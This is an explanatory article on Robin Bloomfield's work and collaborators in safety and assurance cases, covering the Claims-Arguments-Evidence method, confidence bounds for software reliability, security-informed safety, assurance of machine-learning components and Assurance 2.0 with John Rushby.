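# Robin Bloomfield's collaborators, students and influence on AI safety cases

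## Who is Robin Bloomfield, and what is a safety case?

Robin Bloomfield is Professor of System and Software Dependability at City St George's, University of London, and a founder of Adelard, a safety and security consultancy. A dependable system is one that people can justifiably trust, and dependability includes reliability, safety and security. Bloomfield studies how to show that critical systems, such as the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor, are dependable. Much of his work is on safety cases. A safety case is an argument, set out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any critical property, including safety, security and reliability. Researchers have since proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time,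 and some have borrowed from methods that Bloomfield and his collaborators developed for older kinds of machine.

### Career

Bloomfield studied natural sciences at Cambridge and in 1976 joined the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the British electricity utility. He worked there on designing and validating control and safety systems for nuclear power stations, according to City, University of London's *Professor Robin Bloomfield*. He helped found the consultancy Adelard in 1987. City appointed him professor in 2000, and he headed its Centre for Software Reliability from 2003 to 2011. He shares the City post with Peter Bishop, Adelard's chief scientist, and spends most of his time at Adelard, which now belongs to the security company NCC Group.

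He has also advised government, sitting on the UK's Nuclear Safety Advisory Group as an independent member, on a Cabinet Office group for information assurance, and on a Treasury expert group on infrastructure. In 2013 he gave evidence to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, after working on the systemic risks of computer trading. The Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a Fellow in 2014 for leadership in engineering safety-critical systems that contain software, according to the biography attached to his talk *Assuring Transformative Technologies*.

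The same few people did the research, sold the consultancy and helped to draft standards. Their methods therefore grew out of real cases, but when judging their influence, we can't treat every standard that adopted the methods as independent evidence of merit.

### Why British regulators began to ask for an argument

Safety rules long recorded the lessons of past accidents. For example, engineers investigated why steam boilers exploded, and drilling rivet holes replaced punching them. Such rules work while new machines resemble old ones. John Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) describes how Britain moved away from them. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California who later became Bloomfield's co-author, thanks Bloomfield and two York researchers for information on this history. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued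 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it. Regulations should set goals and leave the methods open, and controls should be "reasonably practicable", which means they should be in proportion to the risk and take cost into account. The committee's report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, the new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations requiring hazardous sites to produce what was in essence a safety case. Offshore oil stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended goal-based safety cases, and the industry adopted them. Within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. This before-and-after comparison can't separate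 the effect of safety cases from that of other changes the industry made after the explosion.

Nuclear designers had written safety cases since the 1950s, mostly as long narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered switching to the American pressurised water reactor, whose shutdown system relied on computers. Engineers working on the safety case realised they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They responded with the "structured safety case", which had to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. Bloomfield was at the CEGB in those years, but Rushby credits no individual with the idea.

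### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is Adelard's notation and method for writing such an argument down. Bishop and Bloomfield gave an early statement of it in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998), having developed the ideas in an EU project called SHIP and then in a British nuclear research programme. They defined a safety case as documented evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is adequately safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A case for one plant therefore does not carry over to another without more work.

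In a safety case, a claim is a statement about the system or part of it, and an argument links the claim to its evidence. That evidence can be established facts, assumptions, or smaller claims with their own arguments, so a large case becomes a tree, with a short argument at the top and test reports, analyses and design documents at the bottom. Two independent arguments can also support one claim, so that the claim still has support if one of them is flawed.

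Bishop and Bloomfield distinguished three kinds of argument. Deterministic arguments apply fixed rules to reach a yes or no, as in a formal proof. Probabilistic arguments use statistics to reach a number, such as a failure rate. Qualitative arguments rest on indirect signs, such as staff experience or compliance with a quality standard. In their 2004 paper *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra ranked the three in that order of preference, other things being equal. They also advised engineers to build two argument trees, one to show that the system behaves safely and another to show that the safety case itself is good enough.

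Much of the 1998 paper concerns timing and cost. Software assessment for the reactor protection system at Darlington in Canada took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing the software, and delayed the reactor's start. Bishop and Bloomfield blamed many such problems on treating the safety case as a "bolt-on" accessory, added once the system exists. They wanted designers to draft the case alongside the design, drop designs whose safety would cost too much to demonstrate, and keep the case up to date in service. Adelard's safety case development manual, the *ASCAD Manual*, turned this into guidance for developers, assessors and buyers. It covers new systems, existing systems that need a retrospective case, and off-the-shelf software.

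It seems fair to credit CAE as much to Bishop as to Bloomfield, and to credit Sofia Guerra and other Adelard colleagues with extending it. The two men's joint papers list authors alphabetically, and neither man seems to have published an account of who contributed what. City describes both men's contributions to assurance cases as essential.

### The five building blocks

Early CAE left the step from evidence to claim fairly free, so two engineers could draw the same tree and mean different things by it. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, studied the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps from them. Kate Netkachova was a research fellow at City, where she also worked on security. There are five blocks, set out again by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*:

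- **Decomposition** splits a claim into claims about parts, such as components, hazards or operating modes.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object.
- **Concretion** gives a vague claim a precise meaning.
- **Calculation or proof** derives a claim from others by arithmetic or formal proof.
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches evidence directly to the claim it supports.

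Each step needs a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step is valid. Rushby uses decomposition to show why. If no component of a program raises runtime errors, it may follow that the whole program raises none. But showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe, because parts that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. Sometimes the parts need different claims from the whole. A system that must respond within 10 milliseconds can meet the limit if its three stages take 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and whatever joins them takes no more than 1 millisecond.

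Written generally, a step from subclaims C₁ to Cₙ up to a claim C, with side-claim W, aims at

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ W ⇒ C

so that if all the subclaims and the side-claim are true, C must be true as well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, make this the normal standard in their later, stricter version of CAE. In practice people leave side-claims out of diagrams to save space. Bloomfield and colleagues admit to doing so in their own templates, and add that a real case would have to spell them out and justify them.

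### A worked example

An imaginary reactor has a system that must shut it down when the coolant gets too hot. The top claim of its safety case is that the shutdown system is adequately safe for this reactor. One branch of the case might run as follows.

| Block | What the claim becomes | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | When the coolant passes 500 degrees, the system fails to shut the reactor down less than once in 10,000 demands | Overheating above 500 degrees is the danger that matters, and this failure rate is low enough |
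| Decomposition | Per 100,000 demands, the sensors fail fewer than 2 times, the software fewer than 5 and the shutdown hardware fewer than 2 | The system fails only if one of these three fails, so the total stays below 9 in 100,000 |
| Substitution | A copy of the software on a test rig fails fewer than 5 times in 100,000 simulated demands | The copy matches the installed software, and the simulated demands resemble real ones |
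| Calculation | The copy has handled 60,000 random demands with no failure | The demands are statistically independent, and 95% confidence is enough |
| Evidence incorporation | The test log records those 60,000 successes | The log is complete, and the program that scored the tests would have noticed a failure |

If the software failed on average 5 or more times in 100,000 demands, the chance of 60,000 successes in a row would be at most (1 − 0.00005)^60,000, or about 5%. Such a run is therefore good evidence that the true failure rate is lower.

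If an engineer patches the installed software after the tests, the substitution no longer holds, even though the log is still accurate. The scoring program might also be based on the same misunderstanding as the software it scores, and so pass wrong answers. The HARMONICS project's public case study of a Stepwise Shutdown System, part of which Rushby reprints, addresses concerns like these in branches on whether the test cases are realistic and whether the scoring program's own failures would be noticed.

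The concretion is the step I would not let a reviewer hurry past.

Suppose a burst pipe can damage the core before the coolant reaches 500 degrees. Then the reactor is unsafe, even though every claim lower in the table is true and the tests are excellent. Similarly, Rushby reports that some serious airliner incidents have come from wrong requirements, but none from software that failed to meet its requirements.

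### The York tradition and the debt to Toulmin

Tim Kelly, John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the other common notation for safety cases besides Adelard's, in the 1990s. A GSN "goal" corresponds to a claim, a "solution" to evidence and a "strategy" to an argument. GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications.

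CAE and GSN differ mostly in emphasis. CAE users put more weight on the written justification for each step, while GSN users put more on the overall structure of the argument. York's researchers collected reusable "patterns" for complete arguments, whereas CAE blocks cover single steps, which makes it easier to state the conditions under which they are valid. Rushby adds that GSN lets an author link a goal to subgoals without a strategy in between, but CAE does not let an author link a claim to subclaims without an argument. However, Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes the argument element as optional where the reasoning is straightforward. The company's software tool, ASCE, can draw diagrams in both notations.

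Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people argue outside formal logic. In Toulmin's scheme, a claim rests on particular facts, called grounds. A warrant states why facts of that kind support such a claim, and backing supports the warrant. Bishop and colleagues equate evidence in CAE with Toulmin's grounds, and the argument with his warrant and backing combined. They find a similar match for GSN. Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence "unfortunate" because Toulmin gave up the separation of reasoning from subject matter that lets a logician check an argument's form on its own.

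Because of this shared ancestry, a tree of claims and evidence in a later document does not by itself show Adelard's influence. The five blocks and their side-claims are much better signs of it.

### Who uses it

The fullest account of adoption is City, University of London's *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, an impact case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research. City wrote it to show its own impact, so it is one-sided. Its strongest evidence is published documents that anyone can look up. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guidance on assessing nuclear software uses the CAE blocks as a core part, and a 2018 British code of practice on security and safety in connected vehicles also draws on CAE. City also reports that over 100 managers and engineers from a major hazards site had taken Adelard's course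 in the blocks and in elements of Assurance 2.0.

Other figures are less certain. Adelard, which sells ASCE, says that more than 300 organisations use it and that at least half of those use CAE. Bishop and colleagues had earlier described putting their ideas into Ministry of Defence standards, including a new version of Def Stan 00-56 that required explicit safety arguments for software. They influenced British practice partly by helping to write these standards.

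Safety cases are widely used, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found only poor evidence that the method improves safety. The evidence consisted of literature reviews, interviews with practitioners, and accounts of big projects that amount to detailed anecdotes. All three authors work at York, where GSN was developed, and have no obvious motive to disparage the method. They stress that most other safety activities also lack good evidence that they work.

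### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), has made a more specific complaint. She argues that people trying to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised her point as being that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who present it, when the regulator ought to act as an adversary. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University replied by asking why the engineers who check designs in civil aerospace are not badly affected by the same bias.

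Britain lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report listed safety cases among the major contributors to the loss and described a "culture of paper safety". Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development, but consider others credible, including confirmation bias.

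Defenders of the method mostly accept this criticism and answer that independent challenge has to be part of the work. Rushby recommends that several reviewers with different points of view examine a case vigorously, looking for defeaters (stated doubts about any part of it) much as engineers look for hazards in a system. Bloomfield and colleagues tried this on their templates for autonomous systems in two workshops, where defence officials and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters. They also suggest writing a counter-case, a structured argument against the claim. A counter-case addresses Leveson's point better than an ordinary review does, because whoever writes it has to start from the possibility that the system is unsafe.

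The reply depends on somebody actually challenging the case. In 2015, Rushby worried most that a case written for a single system might have no readers beyond its developers and the regulator, far fewer than a published standard has. He proposed that engineers build most cases from templates that a wider community had already examined.

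## What did colleagues and students add on probability, security and machine learning?

Reviewers who challenge a safety case seldom refute it outright. More often they become less confident in it, and somebody then has to decide whether the remaining confidence is enough. Bloomfield's colleagues at City's Centre for Software Reliability have used probability theory to study that decision. Others at City and Adelard examined how attacks on the system, or components that learned their behaviour from data, affect a safety argument.

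### How much confidence is enough?

In the early 1990s British regulators had to decide whether to license Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor with software in its main protection system. The system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this requirement. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be low enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted this figure, and later testing supported it.

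At one stage people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Nobody had stated how confident they were or what to do about the remaining doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and their co-authors Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright asked whether such reasoning can ever be sound.

Let P be the system's unknown probability of failure on a demand. An expert is willing to state one belief about it, that P is no greater than y, with confidence 1 − x. The doubt is x. To be cautious, assume the worst that fits this belief. If the expert is right, P is exactly y, and if the expert is wrong, the system fails every time. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then at most

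(1 − x)·y + x·1 = x + y − xy

Suppose an engineer wants to use 0.001 in the whole plant's safety case and has evidence for the stronger claim that P is below 0.0001. Setting x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x equal to 0.001 gives a doubt of about 0.0009, so the engineer needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. With 99% confidence, the bound is just over 0.01, ten times too large. An even stronger claim would hardly lower that bound, because the doubt makes up nearly all of it.

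Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing, and too conservative to be useful by itself. But a fairly short run of successful operation changes it a great deal. They worked out the bound for an expert who claims that P is below 0.0005:

| Demands without a failure | Bound if the expert began 90% confident | Bound if the expert began 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
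| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

A system that always fails cannot pass even one demand, so a single success rules out the original worst case. After 50 successes, the worst case for the more confident expert is a system that fails about once in 50 demands, because a much less reliable one would almost certainly have failed by then and a more reliable one would do less harm in future.

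The bound never falls below 0.0005, no matter how long the run is, because the expert has not said how far below 0.0005 the true value might lie. It can fall further if the expert also gives some probability that the system has no faults at all. An expert who is 99% confident in the claim, and 90% confident that the system is perfect, gets a bound of 0.000118 after 50 demands. The five authors thought engineers could more comfortably defend a belief that a very simple program with some formal proof behind it is perfect than a belief that a complex program fails extremely rarely. Someone assessing a neural network that recognises pedestrians could hardly defend a belief that it is perfect.

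The method has limits, which its authors set out. It needs realistic demands and reliable scoring, as the test log in the shutdown example does. The bound also applies only to the next demand, so an engineer can't simply multiply it to get the chance of surviving a whole service life. The starting confidence still depends on expert judgement.

British rules already required operators to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. After Sizewell B, members of a government study group suggested also requiring them to be as confident as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted this suggestion by the time of the 2011 paper, but the nuclear regulator's 2006 principles did require independent "confidence-building", in which a team separate from the supplier checks the finished software and the test programme.

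### Strigini and Popov

Lorenzo Strigini, another member of the City centre, took the argument to systems whose claimed failure rates are far too low to test. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, considered a new aircraft whose makers claim a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flights. Suppose the assessors are 99% sure of this claim, and sure that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The bound on the risk of the next flight is then

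0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the safety argument is mistaken, so proving an even lower failure rate would make no practical difference. The 99% and the one in 1,000 are illustrations, and the three authors want companies and regulators to find out how often accepted claims have actually failed, and how badly. Bloomfield was not an author, though the calculation of how the bound improves with safe operation comes from the 2011 paper he co-wrote.

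Road vehicles raise a further difficulty because they do crash. If the target is one death in ten billion miles, the classical method needs about 30 billion miles without a death to give 95% confidence. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads when Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) took up the problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Strigini, but not Bloomfield, was a co-author. The paper's method lets assessors include what they knew before the road tests, for example that engineers had verified a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. The assessors state how confident they are that the car meets its target, and the method finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that confidence.

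If a car has had no crashes, the cautious assumption is that a car that meets its safety target only just meets it. After a crash, it can be more cautious to assume that a car meeting the target would be far safer than the target requires, because the crash is then stronger evidence against the claim that the car meets it. Assessors who miss this may be optimistic when they think they are being careful. Zhao and colleagues also warn against basing safety claims on the falling rate at which human drivers take over from the computer, though that trend is useful for planning tests.

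Peter Popov, also at City, later joined Strigini and others in comparing two ways to test such cars, either by logging ordinary miles or by testing selected dangerous scenarios, such as a child running into the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of failure per scenario and finds that neither way is always better, although scenario testing looks more efficient. Bloomfield was not an author of this paper either.

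### When someone wants the system to fail

All of these calculations treat failures as accidents. Kate Netkachova, who worked with Bloomfield on the CAE blocks, also worked with him on security-informed safety, which is safety analysis that counts attacks as well as accidental faults among the causes of harm. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) defines safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from the environment. Engineers had long handled the two with separate standards and teams. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that the "air gap" between safety systems and the outside world is often a myth. Many had assumed that this gap, or a system's unusual software, kept attackers out.

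They reviewed safety cases written in CAE and found that a large part of a case has to change once it accounts for attacks. One change concerns how the case treats separate barriers against an accident. In a chemical plant, for example, the control system might let the pressure rise dangerously once in 100 years, and a separate safety system might fail to respond once in 1,000 demands. If the two fail independently, an accident should happen about once in 100,000 years. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an intruder gets into both systems, raises the pressure and disables the response, the true risk is about a hundred times the calculated one. Both original failure rates are still correct, but the intruder makes the two failures happen together, so multiplying their probabilities no longer gives the right answer.

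Attackers have tried something close to this. *Security Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, 2019) describes malware called Triton, which came to light at a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant in December 2017. The intruders had been inside the plant's systems for about two years and had tampered with both the process controls and the safety system.

Some safety features also help attackers. Many trains and power stations are designed to stop when something goes wrong, so anyone who can trigger a fault can halt the service. The evidence in a safety case also needs protection, since someone could falsify a test report. Bloomfield wants the safety case to claim explicitly that its evidence is trustworthy, but notes that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive".

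The same scrutiny can show that an alarm is exaggerated. In 2013 a speaker at a security conference used a flight simulator to demonstrate taking over an airliner from an Android phone. In CAE terms, applying that result to a real aircraft is a substitution, which needs a side-claim that the simulator matches the aircraft. Netkachova and Bloomfield judged that it did not, and that the attack would not work on certified flight systems.

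These ideas reached official British guidance through PAS 11281, the 2018 code of practice for connected vehicles. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, then the government's security advisory body, sponsored the code. Bloomfield lists it among Adelard's projects, along with a similar code for railways that was still a draft in January 2019. An annex to the vehicle code adapts a diagram from earlier work by Netkachova and colleagues, showing where safety and security conflict. One example is a door that stays locked when its access system fails, which keeps thieves out but traps people in a fire. Adelard influenced the guidance by helping to write it, as it had with the earlier defence standards.

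### Assuring a machine that learned its behaviour

In about 2018, Bloomfield and his colleagues began to study self-driving vehicles in a project called TIGARS. Adelard and City worked on it with the company Witz and two Japanese universities, Nagoya and Kanagawa. Popov also took part. The UK Department for Transport and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme supported the project. That programme was based at York, where GSN was developed, so the two British traditions had some contact.

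Bloomfield sketched a safety case for an experimental vehicle with Heidy Khlaaf, Philippa Ryan and Gareth Fletcher, who all worked at Adelard. They started from the vehicle's use in society and worked down to the machine learning, noting each place where they could find no adequate evidence. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019) reported some of the results.

One gap arose because teams build such vehicles as platforms for trying out technology and gradually turn them into products. But nobody can work out how far to trust a component before deciding what the vehicle is for, because a part that is good enough for a test track may be unfit for a city's transport system.

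Another gap was in the methods researchers had developed to prove that an image classifier is robust at a given point. Robust here means that the classifier's answer stays the same for all images within a small distance of a given image. Bloomfield and colleagues objected mainly that the choice of distance is arbitrary and matches human vision poorly, and that nobody can list in advance all the images a vehicle will encounter. An attacker can also cover up a stop sign instead of making subtle changes to pixels.

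They also checked the ordinary software around the learned model, using standard tools for finding faults in C code. In YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let the program load wrong but plausible weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network does. A car could therefore be unsafe despite an excellent argument about the trained network, because the program had loaded a slightly different one.

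Earlier work had listed gaps, and the 2021 safety case templates provided draft arguments that others could reuse. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a component that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. One template deals with a guard, a simpler, well-assured component that checks or limits a less trusted one while it runs. Engineers can then base most of the safety argument on the guard, which they can analyse, provided that it can detect the dangerous failures in time.

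### AI in nuclear plants

Adelard has since applied this approach to the nuclear industry, where Bloomfield started. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the study *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) from the company. Adelard completed a two-document successor, ONR report RRR-133, in March 2026.

The longer one, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), concludes that an AI component cannot at present be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. The British nuclear industry justifies software in two ways: the developers show that they followed good practice at every stage, and an independent team builds confidence in the finished product, as the 2006 principles required. Adelard argues that AI undermines both kinds of justification.

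Good practice catches mistakes as engineers turn a specification into a design and then into code. An AI component usually has no complete specification, because if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead. They also can't trace a wrong answer to a faulty part and repair it, since retraining may change the answers to every other input.

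Independent testers do little better. They test conventional software around the boundaries where its behaviour should change and assume that it behaves regularly in between. But a neural network may fail far from any boundary a tester would think of. Adelard also advises operators not to rely on the confidence scores that some models attach to their answers, because there is little evidence that the scores match the chance of being right.

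The company does not conclude that nuclear sites should avoid AI. It wants the wider system to tolerate the AI's failures, or else to detect them and recover, and it wants the benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades that risk as follows:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
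| Monitors or people can readily detect failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

The first column depends on showing that the AI cannot interfere with safety, which may be difficult even for a system that only gives advice. Adelard rates such systems as low risk in general, but warns that one could be dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision. People are also unreliable at catching wrong answers that look right. The route map therefore starts with uses such as predicting when parts need maintenance, then moves to systems that guards can limit, and finally to safety-critical uses. Five years after its first route map, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first of three phases.

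ONR's published copies hide the authors' names, but the route map's bibliography credits the longer document to Nick Chozos, Luke Emmet, Gareth Fletcher and Luke Hinde. Bloomfield, the first-named author of the 2021 study, is not among them, so at Adelard, at least, the approach no longer depends on him. The route map also cites his 2007 work with Littlewood and Wright on confidence, and later work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, on how doubt should affect decisions about risk.

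### Khlaaf's later work

Khlaaf brought ideas from safety engineering into arguments about AI policy. In 2020, while still at Adelard, she co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. Its proposals included third-party audits and the sharing of incident reports. The report had nearly sixty authors, too many to credit her or Adelard with the main ideas. Adelard later grouped it with other statements of AI principles, and complained that such documents contain very little on how to apply the principles to a real system.

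In 2023, at the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf proposed a framework for assessing the risks of AI systems. It uses an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. This resembles the older rule that a safety case holds only for a stated use and setting. She also distinguished safety from alignment with human values or intentions, because a system can do what its designers intended and still hurt people.

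Khlaaf became more critical after joining the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of the AI industry. In a 2025 paper, she and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". By this they meant replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones, making it easier for AI to enter military use under lower standards than other defence systems must meet.

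Unlike a reactor, a general-purpose model has no single use or setting, so developers have no obvious list of demands on which to measure a failure rate. Many instead test for particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests are worth doing, but they can't replace a safety case for a specific use. A military buyer has a specific use in mind and could reasonably ask for such a case.

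### Students

There is little record of whom Bloomfield supervised. The joint papers described above do not identify Netkachova or Khlaaf as his doctoral student. The 2016 article lists Netkachova at both Adelard and City, and the 2019 paper lists Khlaaf only at Adelard. Both are better described as colleagues.

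## What did Bloomfield and John Rushby change with Assurance 2.0, and what do they ask of AI?

Bloomfield has written most of his recent work on method with John Rushby of SRI International. Rushby's background is in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a design or program does what it should. He shared the Computer-Aided Verification Award in 2012 and, in 2021, an award for the most influential paper of a 1992 conference on automated deduction. Both wrote about the assurance of AI software as early as 1988, Bloomfield for the nuclear industry and Rushby for NASA.

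Their joint method, Assurance 2.0, is a stricter version of CAE. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set it out as a manifesto in *Assurance 2.0*, and Bloomfield presented it to a British safety symposium in February 2021. The manifesto does not separate their individual contributions. SRI International says several of the ideas are not new, but claims that the way they fit together is.

### Why make the method stricter?

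Engineers often see assurance as a slow and costly task that begins after the real work is done. Bloomfield and Rushby had also seen people struggle to apply assurance cases to machine learning and security, and in the AI community, which had no tradition of writing them. They argued that rigour saves effort, because an engineer choosing from five kinds of step, each with stated conditions, knows what the next step has to achieve.

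They also wanted to counter confirmation bias, which Leveson had found in safety cases. Outside reviewers are a good defence against it, but they usually arrive late and only occasionally. In the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore build some of the challenge into every step.

### Deductive steps, defeaters and counter-cases

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished assurance case to be deductive unless that proves impossible. In a deductive step, the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. The steps in most assurance cases are inductive, meaning that the subclaims strongly support the claim without guaranteeing it.

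For example, an engineer might argue that a test process is sound because the procedure and the scoring program are sound and the tested software is the software that will run. This argument is inductive, since something else could have spoiled the tests. It becomes deductive if the engineer adds a side-claim that nothing else could have spoiled them, and supports it with a search for other threats. Early in a project, nobody may have done that search. The engineer can then add a side-claim noting only that something is missing, and leave it without evidence as a reminder.

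To accept the whole case, belief in it should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. To meet this standard, engineers look for two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, perhaps because it concerns an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The engineers must refute each defeater, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it as a residual risk. They record the refuted ones so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how they answered it.

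*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) is a longer treatment. It also covers eliminative argumentation, in which engineers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

A counter-case, which argues against the top claim, needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A separate team writing the counter-case would probably think of more surprising objections, but might build an argument so different that its objections don't apply to the original case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest deriving the counter-case from the original by attacking each claim. In 2020 they still thought trials were needed to find out whether counter-cases are useful.

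### From something measured to something useful

Many assurance cases contain ad hoc explanations of why a method such as statistical testing works. Assurance 2.0 moves these into "theories", reusable arguments that experts review once and engineers then apply in many cases. This partly addresses Rushby's worry in 2015 that a case for a single system has too few readers.

Theories matter most where a case moves from what someone measured to what they want to know. Suppose a test report records that a protection system passed 10,000 tests. Almost any system will eventually do that if nobody counts the failures, so the measured claim should be that the system handled 10,000 demands in a row without failing, and that no other failures occurred. The useful claim is that the system will rarely fail in service. A theory of statistical testing links the two claims, with side-claims like those in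 the shutdown example.

### How much is a piece of evidence worth?

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that their scoring program is sound, and their evidence is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, a program that misreads the new ones could have done just as well on the old version. In that case the evidence adds nothing, although the engineers will still be about 95% sure after seeing it, which may look like strong support.

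Confirmation measures, which come from the philosophy of probability, detect this. Let P(e | c) be the chance of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) the chance of seeing it if c is false. The measure that Bloomfield and Rushby use as their example, from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

If the good performance on the old version was 90% likely whether or not the scoring program is sound, the measure is 0. The engineers might then plant faults in the new version and find that the program catches them all. If a sound program would do this 90% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the measure is 0.8. That result would raise an initial 50% confidence in the program to 90%.

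These figures are only illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating the measure. They expect reviewers to get most of the benefit by judging the two chances as low, medium or high.

### Combining confidence

If every step is deductive, the top claim is true whenever all the claims at the bottom are true. Suppose there are n of them and the assessor's confidence in each is p₁, p₂ and so on. If they are independent, confidence in the top claim is at least

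p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts them from one:

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The sum of doubts is safe to use even when the claims are not independent. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer it for steps that are not fully deductive, but then the assessor has to add doubt about the step itself to the sum.

If a case has 20 claims, each held with 99% confidence, multiplying the confidences gives about 82%, and subtracting the total doubt from 100% gives 80%. At 95% each, the results are 36% and zero. A large case therefore needs very high confidence in every claim. Even 82% leaves a doubt of 18%, which is too large to support a claim of a very low failure rate under the worst-case assumption of the 2011 confidence bound.

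The manifesto uses such calculations mainly to find weak places in an unfinished case. Bloomfield and Rushby had reason to be wary of using them to judge a finished one. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had examined 12 earlier schemes for quantifying confidence in a case, and made every one produce implausible results by adjusting its inventors' own examples. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby treat probability as one of four ways to look at confidence, alongside logical soundness, the search for defeaters, and remaining risks.

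### Can any case meet this standard?

Making a step deductive moves the doubt from the step into a side-claim. In the example of the test process, the engineer closed the gap by claiming that nothing else could have spoiled the tests, which nobody can prove about a real test campaign. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this doubt remains. They liken a case to a proof whose premises are only plausible, which makes its conclusion only plausible too. The side-claim gives reviewers a definite statement to challenge, but a manager who sees a chain of valid steps may think the conclusion has been proved.

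Indefeasibility is harder to defend, because nobody can rule out a future discovery that would overturn a belief. In their later papers, Bloomfield and Rushby describe the test as being unable to conceive of such a discovery, but an unimaginative team could pass that test easily.

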